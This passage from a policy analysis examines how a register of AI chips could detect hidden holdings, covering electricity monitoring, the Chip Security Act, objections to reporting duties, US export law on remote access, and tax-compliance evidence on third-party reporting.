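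Meters could expose hidden chips indirectly. If a developer released a model that must have taken 10^26 operations to train, but the meters in its declared chips recorded a total of only 6 × 10^25, other chips must have done the rest. The authority would need a good independent estimate of the operations used in training, and a careful developer could avoid this check by not releasing the model.

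### Electricity

Data centres already have electricity meters, so Ansari rates power monitoring as ready now for coarse detection. An authority could get the readings from the utility, which has less reason than the chip owner to falsify them.

A power reading sets a limit on how many chips can be running at full load. At CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per GPU, 3,800 H100s need about 5.6 megawatts. If the invented company declared that many but its meter showed 7 megawatts, the extra 1.4 megawatts would be enough for about 950 more H100s, and the authority would have a good reason to visit.

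But suppose that the meter shows an average of 5.6 megawatts. That matches the declaration, and it also matches other possibilities:

| What could be in the building | Computing power in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 3,800 H100s at full load | 3,800 |
| 5,000 H100s averaging 76% of full load | 5,000 |
| about 2,480 B300s at full load | about 6,200 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's figure of 2,258 watts for a B300 and counts each B300 as two and a half H100s. The company could hide its extra 1,200 H100s by running all 5,000 a little less hard, and chips in storage use no power.

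The estimate of power per chip also introduces error, because cooling and other equipment vary between buildings. If that figure is off by 10%, an estimate of 5,000 chips is off by about 500. High power use does not prove that the equipment is for AI, because climate models and financial simulations also run on large computers. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

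Electricity may be more useful for finding undeclared buildings. An authority could ask utilities for a list of large customers and compare it with the declared data centres, or look for waste heat with infrared cameras. These methods should work for a 100-megawatt campus but probably not for 760 H100s, which need only about 1.1 megawatts, an amount an ordinary factory might use. One training run in Ansari's survey, for the language model BLOOM, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

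### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon legally require direct checks on exported chips. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, as ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported.

By early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which was the last approval it needed from congressional leaders, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, which Congress has done every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said negotiators had changed the act very little.

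The act would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Under the March text, which Rehman quotes, the mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits or inventories also qualify. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says this choice is an advantage because audits would suit data centres that are not connected to the internet. The choice also means that the act does not guarantee any particular check. ZDNet Korea noted that the bill required neither location tracking nor remote shut-off, and that existing business practices could qualify.

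The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account from MIT Technology Review and adds that the representatives never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence two weeks later makes the association's position hard to maintain, at least for newer chips.

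The deadlines are long. The March text would give the department a year from enactment to require the mechanisms, so if the act became law this month, the requirement might not apply until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030. The department would also have a year to write a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone somewhere forbidden. Companies would then at least have to report chips that stop responding, after a reasonable time for repairs.

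The act covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. It would not cover chips that stay in the United States and, judging by the March text, it also seems not to cover chips already abroad unless they move again.

Another provision would let the department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this to be compulsory rather than optional, because the records would help enforcement now and could help verify a treaty later. Without the records, a company could satisfy the act by having an auditor check its chips against the company's own inventory, and the auditor would never learn about any chips the company had left out.

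## The case against a reporting duty

Few critics have written about a chip register itself. Most of the arguments against one come from disputes over related rules, such as the 2024 proposal on large models and clusters, the Chip Security Act, and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped how much computing power most countries could buy. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Only two of the objections below would rule out every kind of reporting duty.

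| Objection | What it would rule out |
|---|---|
| Computing power is a poor measure of risk | Computing thresholds as the trigger for overseeing AI models |
| Compliance is costly and drives buyers to rivals | Licences, caps and duplicate records |
| Spies and thieves would want the file | One detailed file with a careless keeper |
| Allies would resent American tracking | An American keeper, and exemptions for American firms |
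| A register makes later restrictions easier | Any duty |
| BIS lacks the legal authority | Some duties on cloud companies, until Congress acts |
| Outsiders can already estimate holdings | Any duty |

### Computing power as a measure of risk

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that a model trained with a huge amount of computation may be harmless, while a smaller, better-made one may be dangerous. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* asked BIS to replace its computing thresholds with performance thresholds that would change as AI did. The Center was also concerned that contributors to open-source projects may not know who "owns" a model and so could not fill in the form.

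This is a good argument against treating a large training run as dangerous in itself. But export law bars Chinese companies from buying H100s whatever they would train on them, so an agency enforcing that law needs to count H100s. A chip count also shows an authority overseeing developers who could be training a model before there is a model to test. The open-source problem mostly doesn't apply to chips, because someone owns them even if no one owns the model. The Center for Data Innovation itself accepted that collecting data would help the government understand the country's AI industry and its vulnerabilities.

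The objection is still partly right. If developers learn to get the same performance from fewer chips, a threshold set for today's largest models will miss some dangerous future models. The authority would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would require more firms to report.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* similarly argues that knowing where a chip is tells regulators little about who is using it. This is a reason to ask operators about their customers as well as their chips.

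### Compliance costs and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99% of the US chip industry's revenue, argued that the Diffusion Rule's caps and paperwork would drive foreign customers to suppliers such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, and that the United States would look like an unreliable supplier. It did not estimate the sales its members would lose.

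The association's specific objections are more persuasive than its general warning. The rule capped each middle-tier country at 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and a single hyperscaler could have used up a country's allowance. The rule would also have counted the same computing power several times as unfinished chips crossed borders. In the association's example, 0.9 million TPP of real capacity was counted as 2.7 million. Some members' products had nearly quadrupled in TPP in two years, so any fixed threshold would soon cover much smaller purchases.

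Most of these objections concern caps and licences. A report due the month after a sale can't stop the sale, as a cap can. A register that gives each chip an identifier would list each chip only once, even if it had moved. But a threshold that isn't updated would be a problem for reporting, because it would cover smaller and smaller buyers over time.

The association also conceded that a server maker typically knows the end user. It wanted an exemption to cover sales through distributors, so it argued that a server maker has to understand a data centre's intended use, networking and power before it can supply the right machines. It had a motive to exaggerate, but the same industry can't easily argue now that server makers have nothing to report. The association also said that semiconductor companies couldn't control remote use of chips. That objection applies directly to the November 2026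 rule, which makes suppliers collect information about a data centre's customers, and it suggests putting that part of the duty on the operator.

The November rule is still open for comment. Morrison Foerster singles out two features that affect the rule's breadth, its threshold and the way it adds linked data centres together, as issues for industry to raise. Channel NewsAsia's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expects new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months and says lenders wait when nobody can tell them when the chips will arrive. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that the Malaysian bank CIMB's worst case would cut Malaysia's 2027 growth by 0.19 percentage points. That case assumes six months of disruption to data centres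 and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction.

These are mainly the burdens of needing a licence. To spare American-owned buyers in the five countries that burden, BIS asked their suppliers for monthly reports instead.

Sellers also fear losing customers' trust. The Semiconductor Industry Association's chief executive warned in *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that rushed security features could undermine global confidence in American chips. DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but objects that a government mandate would make the whole American AI industry look state-controlled. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers in *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction* that the bill does not require kill switches or anything else that would hinder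 a chip. Buyers may not be reassured, since they worry about what Washington might do later, but a sales report would at least leave the chip itself unchanged.

Supporters of the bill say the commercial argument favors it. The Foundation for American Innovation argues in *The Chip Security Act* that the United States can export more widely if it is confident that chips reach their intended buyers. But sellers have no guarantee that Washington would loosen its controls in return for better information.

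### A central file as a target

A thief could use a complete register to find buildings that contain millions of dollars' worth of servers. A foreign intelligence service could learn from it how much computing power each AI developer has, and an enemy could use it as a target list in a war. A smuggler could copy genuine serial numbers from it onto false paperwork.

The closest published criticism is of mechanisms inside the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a back door for the US government. Despite repeated assurances that Clipper was secure, a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison is imperfect because a list of sales doesn't create a back door. But official assurances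 that a chip register was secure would deserve the same suspicion, particularly if BIS kept it on the outdated technology that Avellar describes.

Sellers and operators already store much of this information, so spies can already try to steal it from them. The extra danger comes from merging their records. An authority could reduce that danger by holding only each firm's total and leaving addresses and serial numbers with the firms until two totals disagreed. It could also have a private or non-profit organization keep the merged records.

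Without serial numbers, the authority can't tell when two firms have declared the same chip, and a company could cover a shortage by counting another's chips as its own. But details that make the file more useful for finding hidden chips would also make its theft more damaging.

### Allies and American tracking

Singapore has reacted to the November rule with both cooperation and irritation. The government called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce foreign export controls but can help US officials check chips there. Wong also said the government already knows exactly how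 data centres in Singapore deploy their advanced chips.

The irritation is mostly about unequal treatment. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes a two-tier system in which Singaporean operators need licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. It also reports that, according to Singapore's home affairs ministry, the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help Singapore's investigation of server sales, despite repeated requests.

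Congress has considered a similar preference for American companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have let US-headquartered companies certify that all their chips were accounted for, if the Commerce Department was satisfied with the companies' control over the chips. A foreign government could reasonably ask why an American company's certification should count for more than a local company's.

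Allies would probably object less if each collected reports from the firms on its territory and shared them with the others. Malaysia's trade minister has already asked Washington for information about companies importing GPUs. A June 2026 amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require the department to explain how its rules could work in countries with strict privacy or data-localisation laws. But two-way sharing would also let foreign governments see American companies' holdings, which Washington may not want.

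Public cooperation from these countries is also weak evidence of how they feel. Malaysia's second finance minister has promised to comply, but the United States has leverage over any country that wants its chips. The Commerce Department says it may impose measures such as import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

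### A first step towards restrictions

A government that knows where the chips are can more easily order their owners to stop using them. People who worry about this would oppose even a cheap, secure and fair register, because they expect officials to find new uses for it. Some supporters do want a register to be used this way. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose theirs as part of a "pause button" for AI.

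Recent US practice partly supports this worry. As WilmerHale explains, the November rule lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports, and BIS may add more countries to the five. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on existing controls on military-intelligence uses. Anthropic shut down access to the models, although IAPS considers it unclear whether current law covers remote use of a model.

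But the department sent that letter and BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule's country caps without a chip register. The lack of a register may have made the caps cruder, since a government that can't tell an honest buyer from a smuggler may restrict a whole country.

A legislature could bar other uses of the data or give the duty an end date, though a later legislature could undo either. No design will satisfy people who think any future limit on computing power would be a mistake. Those who think a limit might one day be necessary would want to start the register early, because building it could take years.

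### Whether US export law covers renting

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of "items". Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that these are commodities, software and technology. A company that rents out chips in Malaysia sends its customer none of these items, since the chips stay in the rack and the customer gets computing time.

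BIS (2009) reached the same conclusion when a company asked about selling computing power over the internet. It advised that the service was not subject to the export rules because the provider ships no product, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore did not have to ask about the customer's nationality. Any controlled software or technical instructions it sent the customer would still count as exports. A US person also needed a licence to provide computing power that they knew would directly help with chemical or biological weapons, or with missiles in certain countries. BIS (2014) returned to this opinion when asked about software that customers use in the cloud without downloading it.

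Many in Washington concluded that the law had to change. On 12 January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). WilmerHale notes that BIS had argued for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the November rule.

BIS can answer that the rule controls hardware. A supplier needs a licence to ship a chip if it knows the data centre will put the chip to a prohibited use, and export controls already depend on how a buyer will use a product. For older shipments, BIS relies on its 2023 control on chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, which, as quoted by Holland & Knight, "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where the Chinese company is the recipient or end user. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about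 past data-centre deals "contestable", and National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed all along without anyone noticing.

The legal case is probably much stronger for new shipments than for chips already in use. When an operator rents more of its existing chips to a Chinese company, BIS calls the change of use a transfer, even though no chip moves. Operators already above the threshold need a licence to continue, but WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition such a licence would lift. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions", so BIS may be able to pressure an operator by restricting its next chip purchase, even if it has no power over the rentals.

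A requirement that suppliers report their exports monthly should therefore remain valid even if a court rejected BIS's position on renting. A requirement that foreign cloud companies report customers when there is no new shipment would have a weaker legal basis. The dispute may also discourage honest reporting, because a company that reports a Chinese customer it has served since 2024 could be admitting to a violation under BIS's new interpretation.

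Congress could settle much of this but has not agreed how far to go. The House text, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, covers remote access by any foreign person to an item under US jurisdiction. The Senate version covers only users connected to a few countries, such as China and Russia, and only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. IAPS considers the Senate version too narrow, because a Chinese company could still train a model on a managed cloud platform. It also warns that a very broad law would give the executive sweeping power over ordinary software services. ITI (2025), a technology trade association, said the idea could harm American companies' competitiveness and asked for at least a narrower scope.

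Neither version would cover an American developer renting chips in Texas. A duty to report those chips would need a different law.

### What outsiders can already estimate

If Epoch AI can estimate the largest holdings from public data, a legal duty would add little more than paperwork when the aim is only to list the biggest AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each use roughly a million H100-equivalents or more, so an authority can tell without an exact count that they are above any likely threshold.

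Public data are much less useful for finding where chips are. The 2025 statistics cited by Head Topics attribute 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue to Singapore but only 1% of chip use, so treating the billing country as the location would have overstated the number of chips there roughly 22 times. Customs data do give a fair picture by country, so Dorsey (2026) of the Heritage Foundation overstates the problem in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* by claiming that "we have no idea where they go".

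Outside estimates mainly miss smaller holdings. Even Epoch AI's unusually narrow range for CoreWeave is 55,000 H100-equivalents wide, more than 70 times the threshold in the November rule. A company that wants to hide chips can also publish nothing. Outside estimates would be more useful as a check on a reporting scheme, because a reported total far below the estimate would be a reason to look for missing reports.

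## Whether third-party reporting stops under-reporting: evidence from tax

No government has run a chip register long enough to learn whether holders declare their chips more honestly when someone else also reports them. But tax authorities have collected reports from employers and banks for decades, and economists have measured how taxpayers behave with and without them. Most of the results suggest that third-party reporting reduces under-reporting, but the exceptions are important for chips.

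### When hiding income pays

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo set out the standard model in *Income Tax Evasion: A Theoretical Analysis* (1972). They treat evasion as a gamble by a taxpayer whose true income the tax authority doesn't know. Sandmo restates the model in *An Evasive Topic* using the tax rate *t*, the probability of detection *p*, and a penalty rate *θ*, which replaces the ordinary tax on any hidden income the authority finds.

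For each dollar hidden, the taxpayer saves *t* if the authority misses it, which happens with probability 1 − *p*. If the authority finds it, the taxpayer pays *θ* instead of *t* and so loses *θ* − *t*. The expected gain is

(1 − *p*)*t* − *p*(*θ* − *t*) = *t* − *pθ*

so the taxpayer will hide some income if

*t* > *pθ*

This holds even for a taxpayer who dislikes risk. Hiding the first dollar hardly changes the taxpayer's income, whether or not it is detected, so the gamble is too small for risk to matter. Dislike of risk does limit how much more the taxpayer hides.

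Suppose the tax rate is 30%, the penalty rate is 60%, and a shopkeeper hides $10,000. If nobody notices, the shopkeeper saves $3,000. If the authority notices, the shopkeeper pays $6,000 instead of $3,000 and is $3,000 worse off. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected gain is

0.95 × $3,000 − 0.05 × $3,000 = $2,700

The gain falls to zero when the chance of detection reaches 50%.

Critics of the model point out that authorities audit far fewer than one taxpayer in ten, so under the model nearly everyone should cheat. Sandmo replies that people may overestimate the chance of an audit, and that some would feel guilty about cheating. The most relevant reply here is that in most Western countries employers report wages directly to the tax authority. An employee who leaves out part of a salary is almost certain to be caught, so *p* is close to 1 for wages even if it is tiny for cash takings.

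A report only has this effect if it exists, is accurate, and leads someone to act on it. Call the chance of all that *q*, and let *a* be the chance that the authority finds the hidden income some other way. Then

*p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*a*

With *a* at 5%, a report that works 90% of the time gives a detection probability of about 90%. One that works 40% of the time gives 43%, and under-reporting would still be profitable at the shopkeeper's tax and penalty rates. Under-reporting breaks even when *q* is about 47%.

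For a chip holder, the gain from hiding chips is whatever the holder earns by selling or using them illegally, and the loss if caught includes fines and lost supplies. Hiding pays if

*p* < gain ÷ (gain + loss)

A cloud company with as much to lose as to gain from under-reporting should stop when the probability of detection reaches 50%. A trading company set up for a single deal might lose only a quarter of what it hoped to gain, so the probability would have to reach 80%. Sandmo also notes that the model assumes everyone who is detected is convicted, though a court may disagree with the tax authority. A gap between two reports about chips can have an innocent explanation, so deterrence depends on the probability of proving under-reporting.

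### Misreporting with and without a third party

In Denmark, employers, banks and public agencies report about 95% of personal income, and taxpayers add the rest themselves. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly selected people in both groups.

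The auditors found that the Danes in the sample had failed to declare about 42% of self-reported income but only 0.3% of income that someone else had reported. Overall evasion was therefore low, even though people cheated a lot where they could.

That comparison alone doesn't prove that the reports kept people honest. Someone who wants to evade tax may choose to be self-employed, for example. The randomly assigned letters are better evidence. People who received a threat declared more self-reported income than those who didn't, but the letters had no effect on income that third parties had reported. An earlier audit had the same pattern. The Allingham-Sandmo model predicts this if *p* is already close to 1 for third-party-reported income, because a threat can hardly raise it.

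The 0.3% may be too low. If an employer reports part of a wage and pays the rest in cash, the employer's records and the employee's return agree, and an auditor who compares them finds nothing wrong. The Danish figure is strong evidence that people rarely contradict a third party's report, but weaker evidence that the reports are complete.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) finds a similar pattern. Johnson, Rose and Rosenbaum (2024), in *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022*, group income by how much of it the IRS learns about from other people:

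| Type of income | Reports from third parties | Share misreported | Projected unpaid tax, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | Yes, and the employer withholds tax | 1% | $9 billion |
| Interest, dividends, pensions and similar | Yes, but little withholding | 6% | $22 billion |
| Sole traders' profits, rents and similar | Few or none | 55% | $179 billion |

Capital gains and partnership income, which third parties report only in part, account for another $71 billion.

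The 6% figure is the best guide to chips because it covers income that third parties report without withholding tax, and chips have no equivalent of withholding. When an employer withholds tax, the government already has the money, so the employee has little to gain from lying. The fairest comparison is therefore between 6% and 55%, which is still a large difference.

The 55% is uncertain because it includes an IRS estimate of evasion that its auditors missed. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individual under-reporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The IRS had not investigated what caused the undetected part. But even if the true rate for sole traders and landlords were half of 55%, it would be more than four times the rate for interest and dividends. The figures also include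 honest mistakes, which the IRS can't reliably separate from fraud. Sole traders have far more room for mistakes than people with savings accounts.

The misreporting rates come from audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016. For 2022, the IRS applied these rates to new income data, assuming that people's behavior had not changed. It was due to publish a projection for 2023 in autumn 2025 but had not done so by September 2026, according to Bell's *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (2026). EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026) reported that the 2022 figures were still the latest in mid-November.

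Banks that report interest also have almost no stake in whether their customers pay tax on it. A chip supplier or cloud company may depend on a few customers, so its reports could be less reliable than a bank's.

### Buyers who want a receipt

A seller charges value added tax (VAT) on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid on its purchases and sends the difference to the government. It would save money by not reporting a sale, but a business customer wants an invoice so that it can deduct the tax. When the customer claims the deduction, the tax authority gets evidence of the sale. Final consumers can't deduct VAT and have little reason to ask for a receipt, so the tax authority doesn't get this evidence for sales to them.

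Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested how much this paper trail matters with two randomised experiments in Chile, covering more than 400,000 firms. The fieldwork took place in 2008, according to *The Role of the VAT for Tax Enforcement*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

In the larger experiment, the tax authority warned randomly chosen firms by letter that it would monitor them more closely. The firms declared more sales to consumers, but the letters had less effect on declared sales to other businesses. Pomeranz concludes that the paper trail had already deterred firms from hiding those sales.

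That result could also reflect collusion. A seller and a business customer who had agreed to keep a sale off both sets of books might have ignored the letter because they felt safe. The smaller experiment makes this less likely to be the main explanation. The tax authority took about 5,600 firms that it suspected of evasion and told a random half that it was going to audit them. The warned firms' suppliers then paid more VAT, but the firms' customers didn't. An auditor who looks through a firm's purchases will see its suppliers' sales, so the suppliers had reason to worry. The customers had probably claimed all their invoices already.

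Firms that buy AI chips get no VAT-style reward for reporting them to a registry, but some have other reasons to put them on record. A company must tell the tax office about its servers to deduct their cost from its taxable profit, and must tell the bank about them to borrow against them. The authority could use this information to detect servers missing from the company's registry declaration, if tax secrecy laws let it see the records.

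The registry could also create this conflict by keeping a chip in the seller's name until the buyer confirms the sale. The seller would want the confirmation, because without it the seller would have to account for a chip it no longer has. The buyer may prefer not to be responsible for the chip. VAT creates the same conflict with the roles reversed. The rule should work well between two established companies, but it fails if the buyer is a shell company. VAT authorities have a similar problem with firms set up to issue fake invoices.

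A server maker that delivers 1,000 chips wants payment for 1,000, and the buyer won't pay for chips that never arrive, so the number on the invoice should be right. But if the buyer is a front for a company in Shenzhen and the seller knows it, both profit from keeping quiet. The Chilean results therefore give some reason to trust suppliers' reports of how many chips they sold, but very little reason to trust what they report about the end user.

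### Lines that nobody else reports

Most of the Danish and American evidence compares income that third parties have long reported with income that they haven't. Two other studies looked at what happened when tax authorities started using new information, and the results were less impressive.

Since 2011, payment processors in the United States have had to report each business's card receipts to the IRS on Form 1099-K. Joel Slemrod, Brett Collins, Jeffrey Hoopes and colleagues studied how this affected small businesses in *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* (2017). Some businesses began declaring receipts equal to or just above the amount on the form. Declared receipts rose by up to 24% among the businesses most likely to be affected. But those businesses also declared higher expenses, which no third party reported, and this offset most of the increase.

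A business that declares exactly what the card company reported is also declaring that it took no cash. That is true of some businesses, but others probably used the form to work out how much they could safely leave out.

*Dodging the Taxman* (Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal, 2017) reports an even larger offset in Ecuador. The tax authority compared companies' returns with third-party information and wrote to companies that seemed to have declared too little revenue. Companies that corrected their returns declared more revenue, and they tended to match the authority's estimate when the letter included one. But they also declared 96 cents of extra costs for every extra dollar of revenue.

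A company that admitted to $100,000 of missing revenue would, on average, have added $96,000 of costs, so its taxable profit would have risen by only $4,000. At a tax rate of 25%, the government would have collected $1,000 instead of $25,000.

Some of those costs may have been real. A company that hides sales may also hide the purchases behind them, because large purchases with few sales would look suspicious. But it is unlikely that so many companies had left out real costs nearly equal to their unreported revenue.

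Suppliers' records could show an authority the invented cloud company's 1,200 undeclared H100s. If the company then behaved like the average company in Ecuador, it would accept the 1,200 deliveries but report another 1,152 chips as sold or scrapped, so its declared holding would go up by 48.

How easily it could do this depends on who else reports those entries. A buyer has to confirm a sale, and a server maker can confirm that it took back a faulty machine. But if a company says it crushed 500 chips in its own yard, there may be no one else who can confirm it.

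A claim that a chip was scrapped is easier to check than a claimed business expense, such as a consultancy fee, because a scrapped chip is still an object with a serial number. The authority could keep a chip on the register until somebody independent had seen it destroyed. The Ecuadorian result suggests that, without such a rule, better reporting of deliveries would mostly lead companies to report more scrapping.

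Matching is also a problem for chips. A company that knows which suppliers report to the authority can declare only the chips it bought from them, leave out any it bought second-hand, and still look honest. If the authority wrote to the company about a gap and stated the number of missing chips, the company would also learn how many of its chips the authority didn't know about. The letters in Ecuador suggest that an authority should ask for an explanation before it reveals its own figure.

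### How many people know

Third-party reporting should fail completely if the two parties can agree on a lie. An employer and a worker could report half the true wage and share the tax they saved. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (2016), Henrik Kleven, Claus Kreiner and Emmanuel Saez ask why this doesn't happen everywhere.

Their answer is that a large firm can't keep the secret. It needs accurate records to run its business, and many employees see those records. Any one of them might report the fraud, perhaps after a quarrel with a manager or because the government offers a reward. If each of *N* people has an independent probability *ε* of revealing the truth in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does is

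1 − (1 − *ε*)^*N*

With *ε* at 1%, which is only an illustration, the results are:

| People who know | Chance that someone reveals the truth within a year |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 200 | 87% |

At the tax and penalty rates in the shopkeeper example, hiding income stops being profitable when the probability of detection reaches 50%. A firm would reach that point once 69 people knew, while a family business where three people knew could keep hiding income for years. In the model, firms above a certain size therefore report honestly even if the government rarely audits anyone.

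*Enlisting Employees in Improving Payroll Tax Compliance* (Todd Kumler, Eric Verhoogen and Judith Frías, 2020) compares the wages that Mexican firms reported to the social security agency with what workers said in household surveys. Under-reporting was common, but larger firms did less of it. A reform then tied workers' pensions more closely to their reported wages, which gave workers who had been indifferent to a false report, or had benefited from it, a reason to object. Compliance improved most for younger workers, who had the most to gain.

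Applied to chips, the model suggests that the largest firms would struggle to under-report. Hundreds of people at a big server maker deal with orders, shipping, installation and payment. A hyperscaler would have to deceive or silence its construction staff, engineers, accountants and auditors to hide a whole data centre.

The number of people who know that a report is false matters more than the size of the firm. An employee knows their real wage and can compare it with the figure on their payslip. A technician who installs a rack of 72 chips in Johor knows that the rack exists, but not what the company told the authority about it. If the company showed its declaration only to a few executives and lawyers, a firm with 2,000 employees might have only five people who could expose the lie. If staff could see how many chips their employer had declared for their own site, many more of them would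 notice a false figure.

The problem is worse for small holdings. A trading company with three people can buy and resell 760 H100s, enough to reach the threshold in the November 2026 US rule, and all three may be complicit. The law can do little about the size of a smuggling firm, but it can require reports from several other firms as well. A smuggler would then need accomplices at the server maker, the landlord and the buyer, or would have to deceive them.

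The chance of exposure also grows over time. A company has to keep a chip hidden for as long as it uses it, whereas an employer that under-reports a wage is done hiding it once the year's tax is settled, though investigators may come back to it. If 20 people know about a hidden chip and each has a 1% chance of talking every year, there is an 18% chance that someone talks in the first year and a 63% chance over five years. Later exposure matters much less to a smuggler that has already sold the chips abroad and closed its company.

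### Sales without a broker

All these results come from systems in which the tax authority knew who should file the reports. The United States has had trouble deciding who should file them for digital assets such as bitcoin.

According to GAO, it recommended more third-party reporting on virtual currencies in 2020, and Congress passed a law requiring it in 2021. The law applies to "brokers", including anyone paid to regularly transfer digital assets for other people. That clearly covers an exchange that keeps its customers' coins, because it knows who they are and what they sell. But people can also keep coins in a wallet that only they control and trade them through software on a public network. The company behind the website they use may never hold the coins or learn its users' names.

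The Treasury required exchanges and other firms that hold customers' assets to report the proceeds of sales from the start of 2025. In December 2024 it extended the duty to some companies that provide access to decentralised trading. Those companies objected that they didn't have the information and would have to redesign their services to get it. Congress repealed the extension before it took effect, and President Trump signed the repeal in April 2025.

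A trader who wants to avoid a report can therefore move coins off an exchange and sell them elsewhere, but nobody knows how many will. The IRS (2024) says it lacks the data to fully account for digital assets in its projections, so there is no good measure yet of what the reports have achieved.

Even the exchanges' reports were incomplete at first. For sales in 2025, exchanges had to report the proceeds but not the purchase price, and tax is due on the difference. A customer who sold bitcoin for $50,000 could claim to have bought it for $45,000 when the real price was $5,000. From 2026, exchanges also have to report the purchase price, but generally only for assets that a customer bought in that year or later and kept in the same account. For coins that people already held when this requirement began, the IRS still has to rely largely on what the owners say they paid.

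Third-party reporting is easier for new AI chips, because there is an obvious firm to report the first sale. Second-hand chips are harder to cover, like cryptocurrency in a private wallet, because two companies can agree on a price by email and send the servers by truck without a broker.

Unlike coins, though, chips need electricity. Even 760 H100s need about 1.1 megawatts, so whoever runs them usually has a landlord, an electricity supplier or both. If the authority can't find whoever arranged the sale, it can still ask the landlord who moved in. That won't help if the chips have gone to a country whose landlords don't report to the authority, or if the company owns the building and nobody finds its electricity bill unusual.

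The repeal also shows the risk of requiring firms to report information they don't already collect. The Treasury asked for names from firms that had built their businesses without collecting them. A landlord asked for the serial numbers of its tenants' chips could reasonably object that it doesn't collect those either. It would find it harder to object to reporting each tenant's name and contracted power.

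### An experiment on chip holders

The tax studies were larger than a study of chip holders could be. The Danish authority could audit more than 20,000 people, and the Chilean one could write to hundreds of thousands of firms. Most of the taxpayers were also trying to save ordinary amounts of money, whereas a state-backed smuggler wants particular chips and may accept losses that would bankrupt a small business. The Danish results can't show how such a smuggler would respond to a higher chance of detection.

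A government could find out how ordinary cloud companies would respond to third-party reporting by copying the Danish and Chilean designs. It would require every operator in the country to declare its chips. Before they filed, it would tell a random half of the operators that it would compare their declarations with reports from suppliers and landlords. Inspectors would then visit operators in both groups and count the chips. If third-party reports deter hiding, the operators told about the comparison should have fewer undeclared chips.

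The inspectors would have to search whole sites instead of sampling from a list, and ask for evidence that chips had been scrapped or resold. If the warned operators admitted to more deliveries but also claimed more scrapping, the reports would have had the same effect as the letters in Ecuador.

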